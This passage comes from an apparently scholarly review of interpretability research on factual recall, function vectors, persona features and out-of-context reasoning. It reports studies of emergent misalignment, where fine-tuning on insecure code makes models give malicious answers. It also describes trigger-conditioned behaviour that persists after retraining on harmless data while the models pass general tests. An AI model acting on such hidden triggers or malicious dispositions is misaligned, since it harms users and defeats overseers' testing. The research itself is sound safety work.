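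A second test used lists containing words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked about "sunlight". With only its recurrent part, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly accepted 32 per cent of such combinations. The rate was 18 per cent when the list contained only the first half of the word and 5 per cent when it contained only the second. So the recurrent part kept traces of the pieces but often lost the information about which ones belonged together. Qwen3.5-27B did not show this effect clearly, since it accepted about half of the words whether the list contained one piece or both.

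Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in an unusual state, which could itself cause errors. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined attention's record of one text with the recurrent summary of another. Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B then answered with the dictionary value from the first text and in the language requested by the second at least 99 per cent of the time, which makes the results on values and languages more convincing. The researchers did not repeat the false-memory tests this way, so those results still rely on deletion.

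The experiment tests memory of the prompt rather than of training, since the weights were the same in every condition. The model must have learned the link between "bed" and "sleep" in training, whichever part of the network uses it. The results show that one model can contain both an exact memory and a looser, more associative one, but not that it stores facts from training in these two ways. Most of the models in the earlier experiments also have no recurrent part.

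### Recall, association and reasoning

The distinction between recall and association is easy to confuse with another one inside models, between reasoning and memory. In 2025, Yihuai Hong and colleagues reported a direction in the residual stream that separates questions requiring reasoning from those requiring memory. Shifting a model's activations along this direction changed its performance on reasoning questions.

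This is evidence that models represent the difference between working something out and remembering it. But completing "The capital of France is" counts as remembering whether the model selects a stored fact or follows an association, so the direction can't show whether these are separate mechanisms. Reasoning questions also tend to differ from factual ones in topic and wording, and the direction could partly reflect those differences.

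### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test needs true and false answers about equally familiar subjects. It should also identify associations without using the interventions being tested. Invented facts make both possible because researchers control all the information the model receives about each person.

Suppose researchers invent a few thousand people whose names give no clue to where they come from. Some training texts state each person's birthplace, in many different wordings. Other texts often mention a second city near the person's name without saying that the person was born there. For example, Mara Tolven might be born in Lyon but appear in many reports of concerts in Turin. The researchers would assign the cities at random and vary how often each appears.

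When asked for her birthplace, the trained model would sometimes answer "Lyon". For another person with the same arrangement, it would sometimes give the concert city instead. The researchers could label each answer using only the training texts. They would also have to check that the model recognized the people in both groups equally well and was equally confident about them.

They would then use half of the people to look for components that affect one kind of answer more than the other, and test those components on the remaining half. They would need to measure each city's score separately because probabilities add up to 1. An intervention that weakens "Lyon" therefore makes "Turin" more probable, even if it doesn't affect the path to "Turin".

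Recall and association would be separate mechanisms if disabling some components lowered the score of the birthplace but not that of the concert city, and disabling others did the reverse. If every intervention weakened both equally, we would have no reason to distinguish them. The test should also include questions about where each person performed. A component that raises the score of the birthplace only when the question is about birth is responding to the relation in the question, whereas one that raises the scores of both cities whichever question is asked is responding only to the person.

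The attention heads described in "Summing Up the Facts" make a mixed result more likely than either extreme. Disabling the heads that respond to both the subject and the relation might remove the right city's advantage over the other while leaving both cities active. Disabling the heads that respond only to the subject might weaken both cities. If so, recall would depend on association but add a selection step, and a model could lose the selection step while keeping the associations, but not the reverse.

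## Do the same accounts explain what models do, and not only what they state?

Besides stating facts, language models translate, imitate a style, give cautious or reckless advice, and behave differently when a certain phrase appears. Often the model has no fact to look up when it does these things, but something still determines which behaviour it produces.

Behaviour needs no separate explanation if attention heads and MLPs do the same jobs when a model links an input to an action as when it links a subject to its attribute.

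### Programs and characters

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet compares a language model to a database that holds programs as well as facts. His programs are functions that turn some vectors into others, and the prompt is a query that selects a program. If someone asks the model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the "program key", while "Shakespeare" and the original poem are the program's inputs. The key corresponds to the relation in a fact, and the inputs correspond to the subject.

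Chollet compares a language model to a continuous database of programs, in which a slightly different request selects a slightly different program. This combines retrieval with something like geometric storage. He calls the comparison "only a mental model", but it implies that small changes in wording should have small effects. The small models that Jang and colleagues trained did not behave this way. They could name almost no capitals when a colon replaced "is".

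*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains what models do in terms of characters instead of programs. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during its original training, because the training text is full of real and fictional people, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an input can bring out a character's tendencies, which then affect how the model responds to everything else.

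This is a dispositional view of behaviour, but it is milder than the dispositional account of facts because it allows that something inside the model corresponds to a character. Marks and colleagues cite evidence from models' internal representations to support it. One could even call it retrieval of characters. It differs most clearly from the program-selection view in predicting that bringing out a different character should also change the model's conduct on unrelated tasks, whereas selecting a different program should change only the current task.

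### Carrying a task in a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that selects a task. Their prompts gave ten examples, such as ten words each followed by its opposite, and then a new word. The model had to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The team then extracted a vector for each task:

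1. They ran the model on many prompts for the task and averaged each attention head's output at the last position.
2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, which made the right answer less probable.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.
4. They chose the heads that produced the largest recovery across all the tasks, and added up those heads' averages for each task.

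The sum is the task's "function vector". In GPT-J, the researchers used only 10 of the 448 heads. They added the vector at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed a word with no examples or with shuffled ones. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six tasks.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, word alone | 5.5 | 57.5 |
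| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, word alone | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |

(The test included only words that the model had got right after ten proper examples.)

One of the six tasks was to name a country's capital. GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, which are strong associates of the country. With the capital vector added, it continues with Amsterdam, which is the country's attribute for one relation. The same vector works for every country, so the link between the Netherlands and Amsterdam must come from the weights, as it did when Jang and colleagues used one direction to restore hundreds of capitals.

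For this task, then, choosing what to do is the same as choosing a relation. The function vector has the same effect as the words "the capital of". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also connects the two, describing the heads found by Todd and colleagues as part of how models recall facts.

When the researchers converted the capital vector directly into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The vector seems to favour a whole class of answers, much like the heads that respond to the relation in "Summing Up the Facts". To test whether it did anything more, they built another vector that favoured the same hundred words to the same degree. With this vector, the model named 58.1 per cent of the capitals, compared with 83.2 per cent with the original. For opposites, the rebuilt vector scored only 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2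 per cent for the original. Function vectors therefore contain more than a preference for certain words. They probably trigger further computation, because they stop working when added in late layers.

That computation differs from task to task. Capitalizing a word, another of the six tasks, requires no stored pair. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) found that MLPs in a version of GPT-2 could turn "China" into "Beijing" by adding a vector taken from an unrelated prompt. The model used this mechanism to recall information from training, but not to copy an answer from the prompt. So the same heads can help select many tasks, while other parts of the network carry them out.

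Combining function vectors can sometimes specify a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when given ten examples of the task. But the same arithmetic gave only 6 per cent for translating the last word into French, where examples gave 45 per cent. If function vectors worked like database queries with fully independent parts, the arithmetic would not work so much better for one task than for the other.

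It is less clear that the model selects a task by matching a key. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied small transformers that had to recognize which of several random processes had generated a sequence. One attention head averaged information from the whole sequence into a vector that represented how probable each process was. This resembles the one-layer network that counted clues in its context. If large models do something similar, they may assemble the query by association and then use it for retrieval.

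Detecting a task and carrying it out may also involve different heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) suggests that "concept vectors" detect the task and function vectors carry it out. It also raises the possibility that concept vectors are only a backup, since the heads that produce them don't seem to affect the answer on ordinary tasks.

### When insecure code changes everything else

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not arise when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The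 effect therefore depended on both the flawed code and the context, which suggested why someone would write such code.

The rate depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites the original figures as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

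A change of character could make a model both write insecure code and praise dictators, whereas a stored link from coding requests to insecure code, or a new program for writing code, would not make it praise dictators. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a change in GPT-4o. They produced the same effect by fine-tuning it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then used a sparse autoencoder to compare its activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million learned features, they selected the thousand whose activation had increased most and tested each by adding it to the original model's activations.

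The feature researchers called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on misalignment. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer of them. The researchers suggest that the model learned malicious and sarcastic characters in its original training, and that fine-tuning amplifies them because they make the bad answers in the new data more probable. The same characters then affect other answers.

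The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. This shows that an internal measurement can reveal a shift in disposition that a particular set of questions misses. It doesn't refute a dispositional view, because other questions might have brought out the behaviour.

### Was the character already there?

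Nadaf looked for the character before any fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences between the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of difference overlapped strongly across four subjects, including medicine and code.

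Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent, and its answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

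This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can use something the model already has, but it doesn't isolate a malicious character. Removing the directions also stopped the model from giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on, so it may have failed to learn the task. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. When Nadaf trained this model on code, the educational version produced at least as many malicious answers as the insecure one, so the contrast that made the original result striking was missing.

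*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Training on human-written documents that strongly activated these features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the training data seems to matter as well as the character it suggests.

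### Similarity instead of character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a change of character is the wrong explanation. They recorded the original model's activations for the training data and for 822 test prompts, then measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the training data's average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that malice always decreased with distance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning predict how well aligned the answers will be afterwards.

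An associative account of behaviour would predict this. An animal that has learned to respond to one tone responds less to other tones the more they differ from it. Fine-tuning could likewise attach a way of answering to one kind of prompt, and other prompts would then elicit it more weakly the less they resembled that kind. However, the figure of −0.73 overstates how predictable single answers are, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to twenty prompts at a time before calculating it and reported the result for the layer that worked best.

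They also compared fine-tuned models with models that were instead told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and malice for models fine-tuned on insecure code and for the two alternatives.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
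| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. When they instead told models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, but that average combines a strong negative correlation in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction produced nearly the same correlation as fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows that the effects of fine-tuning and the instruction often differ, but it gives less support to a general conclusion.

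Their evidence about directions is harder to reconcile with the persona view. In Olmo, the directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical advice and on financial advice, but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one for insecure code. In the model trained on medical advice, removing the medical direction reduced misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. If both datasets had brought out the same character in the same way, removing the insecure-code direction should also have reduced misalignment.

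Distance doesn't explain everything either. Adding one or a few random tokens to a question greatly changed how malicious the answers were, and distance did not predict them. These changes are also a problem for Chollet's picture, in which nearly identical queries should select nearly identical programs. A more cautious version of the persona view could fit both results. Fine-tuning might strengthen several related characters, and the prompt might affect how strongly each one influences the answer.

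*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason the effect spreads so widely "remains contested". Measured rates can also differ considerably when different judges score the same outputs.

### A value without a key

Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a model uses something it learned in fine-tuning to answer a different kind of question. For example, a model trained only to choose the riskier of two options may then describe itself as a risk-taker, even though the options were not labeled as risky in the training text.

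Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied this in Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They then examined the vectors this addition contributed at twenty tokens from a training example and twenty from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. All forty lay almost exactly along one line, even though the battle had nothing to do with the task.

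With h for the residual stream, the fine-tuned addition behaved less like a neuron with a key k and a value v than like a constant:

Key-value memory: h′ = h + f(h · k)v

Constant vector: h′ = h + v

The second formula has no key, so nothing in it corresponds to the "if" part of a rule such as "if the choice is between two investments, take the riskier one". The researchers also trained a single vector without LoRA and added it just before the model's output. This vector worked at least as well as LoRA on the risk task. After training on safe choices, the vector extracted from LoRA favoured words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

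The vector seems to strengthen a general disposition towards risk or caution, which the rest of the network then applies to particular choices. Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the relevant concept and uses it in many tasks, which would explain why one vector has such wide effects. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that single vectors performed almost as well as full fine-tuning on mathematical problems. Its interpretation assumes that a vector can only amplify what a model already contains.

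A constant vector also resembles a function vector, since both change behaviour by being added to the model's activations. Attention heads produce a function vector from the examples in a prompt, and it lasts only as long as the prompt, whereas fine-tuning puts a constant vector into the weights. A task selected for one prompt and a lasting tendency may therefore use much the same mechanism. Both vectors resemble the relation in factual recall more than they resemble a stored fact.

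Two of the other tasks involve something like a stored fact. In one, the model learned how far "City 12345" was from various real cities, and then had to identify the city. In the other, it learned the outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and then had to describe the function. In both, the researchers added their trained vector only at the codename. The codename served as a key, and the vector supplied information about what it stood for, much as early layers add information to a subject's name.

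### Acting on a trigger

Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger, a cue that changes the model's behaviour. They were surprised to find that a constant vector at the last position was enough to produce the right behaviour in nearly all new examples of the same kind, with and without the trigger. A stored rule would seem necessary, because the model must behave differently depending on whether the trigger is present.

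Attention can supply the missing condition. Let h be the vector at the last position, t the vector at the trigger, and Q and K the matrices that produce an attention head's queries and keys. Adding a constant vector x to h changes the head's score for the trigger, apart from rescaling, to

(Qh) · (Kt) + (Qx) · (Kt)

The second term is large only if the trigger's key matches the query that x produces. The constant vector can therefore act as a query that is always present. Most prompts contain nothing that matches it, but when the trigger appears, attention brings information from the trigger to the last position. If that information favours risk, the model makes the risky choice.

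The researchers tested this by restoring the original queries at the last position. When they did so in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They regard this as preliminary evidence, but it suggests that acting on a trigger can closely resemble the last step of factual recall. In that step, attention heads bring an attribute from the subject, though here the output is a choice instead of a name. The result comes from one model and one task, so other triggers may work differently.

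Triggers also make it harder to tell whether a behaviour has been removed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further training on harmless data only hid the behaviour. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data. Like unlearned facts, the behaviour can survive when the usual questions no longer bring it out. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the apparently very rapid realignment in its experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses.

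### Describing behaviour without being told

Fine-tuned models can often describe tendencies such as risk-taking, as Betley and colleagues reported in a separate 2025 study. The model that called itself a risk-taker is hard to explain by a simple link from input to action, because a link from a pair of options to the risky one should not affect an answer to "Are you cautious or bold?" The model can evidently use what it learned in situations unlike those in which it learned it. This differs from inert facts, which models can recall but don't use in a given task.

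The constant vector explains the model's self-description more simply than a stored fact that the model retrieves when asked. In the experiments with Gemma, the vector was active both when the model described itself and when it made choices. A vector that increases risk-taking could make the model more likely to call itself "bold" in the same way that it makes the model more likely to choose a gamble. The description would then be true because it has the same cause as the choices, without the model having consulted any record of its behaviour.

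To tell these explanations apart, researchers could switch the vector off while the model answers questions about itself. If it still described itself correctly, it would have stored the information somewhere else. They could also add a vector that favours caution to a model that was not trained to be cautious, and see whether it immediately described itself as cautious. If it did, self-description would not require memory of past choices.

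The trigger task shows a limit to this ability. Gemma learned to act on the trigger but did not reliably report having one, whether trained with LoRA or a single vector. The common-cause explanation could account for this, because a standing query matches nothing when the trigger is absent. But Betley and colleagues had better results with other models, so the failure may be specific to Gemma or to the training method. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis of single vectors to insecure code and a word game.

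### Comparing recall and behaviour directly

A search found no 2026 studies that directly compare the mechanisms of behaviour and factual recall. The nearest evidence comes from tasks that involve both, such as naming capitals after a few examples. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) also connects the two in theory, by studying how training could lead a model to form a vector that represents a task and use it to recall facts.

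Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that factual recall is one case of a more general operation, in which an active feature activates others through the weights. For example, a feature for "bachelor" can activate one for "unmarried", an association based on meaning rather than on a fact about a particular person. By the same reasoning, a feature for a trigger could activate a feature for an action. Beckmann also describes these associations in the weights as standing dispositions, so on his view the same association can support both retrieval and dispositional belief.

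The difficulty is that nearly any step in a network fits this description. Multiplying a vector by a matrix can mean combining several input features to detect a pattern, or using each input feature to bring out a stored list of outputs. The arithmetic is identical. Beckmann therefore proposes measuring how far an output feature depends on a single input feature:

connectivity ratio = (largest weight into the output feature) / (sum of all weights into it)

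The measure ignores the weights' signs. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests recall, while four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests combination. Beckmann has not tested the measure on a trained model. Presumably, an action that depends on one trigger should score high, and a manner of responding that depends on many small cues should score low.

A fair comparison would teach one model both invented facts, which pair each name with an arbitrary city, and invented habits, which pair each cue with an arbitrary action, such as answering in a list. The training texts for the two would match in number and variety, and researchers would block the same attention heads and switch off the same MLPs in both cases. If the actions depended on the cues through the same components as the cities depended on the names, behaviour would need no separate mechanism. If a constant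 vector could replace the learned habits but not the learned facts, the two would differ in what the weights have to store, because one vector is enough for a habit that applies everywhere, but every name needs its own link to a city.
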